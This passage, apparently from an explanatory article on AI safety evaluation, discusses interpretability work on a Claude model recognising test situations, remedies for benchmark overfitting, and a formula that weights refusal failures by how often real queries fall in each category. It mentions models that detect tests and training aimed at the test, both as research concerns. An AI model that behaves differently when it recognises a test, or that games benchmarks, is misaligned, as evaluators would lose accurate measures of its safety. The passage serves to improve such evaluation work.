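In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) makes a broader case for imperfect tests. The interpretability team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind now measures its progress on objective tasks chosen to stand in for safety goals. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's work on test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model, where activation steering (adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations) worked better than more complex methods. Without a task to score, researchers might have preferred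 the complex methods for their sophistication.

Some remedies follow directly from the experiments. Developers can keep test-like cases out of the training data, optimize several varied benchmarks together, and hold back another for the final check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* also recommends that benchmark designers state which risks they leave out (only 34% do) and draw more test cases from real conversations.

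Another of its proposals is to weight failures by how common each kind of request is:

$$\text{expected failures per query} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries}.$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries. The review's formula multiplies each failure rate by the category's share of queries, which gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, making the latter roughly 800 times as frequent. (The review prints a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Some failures do more harm than others, so the review also recommends weighting them by severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

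Ulurmak and Kurban recommend benchmarks that change, so that models can't learn the answers in advance, along with fixed versions that allow comparisons over time. A developer could use the fixed version to track progress from one model to the next, and new questions to check whether the progress is real. If scores rise on the fixed version but not on the new questions, the training has probably been aimed at the test.
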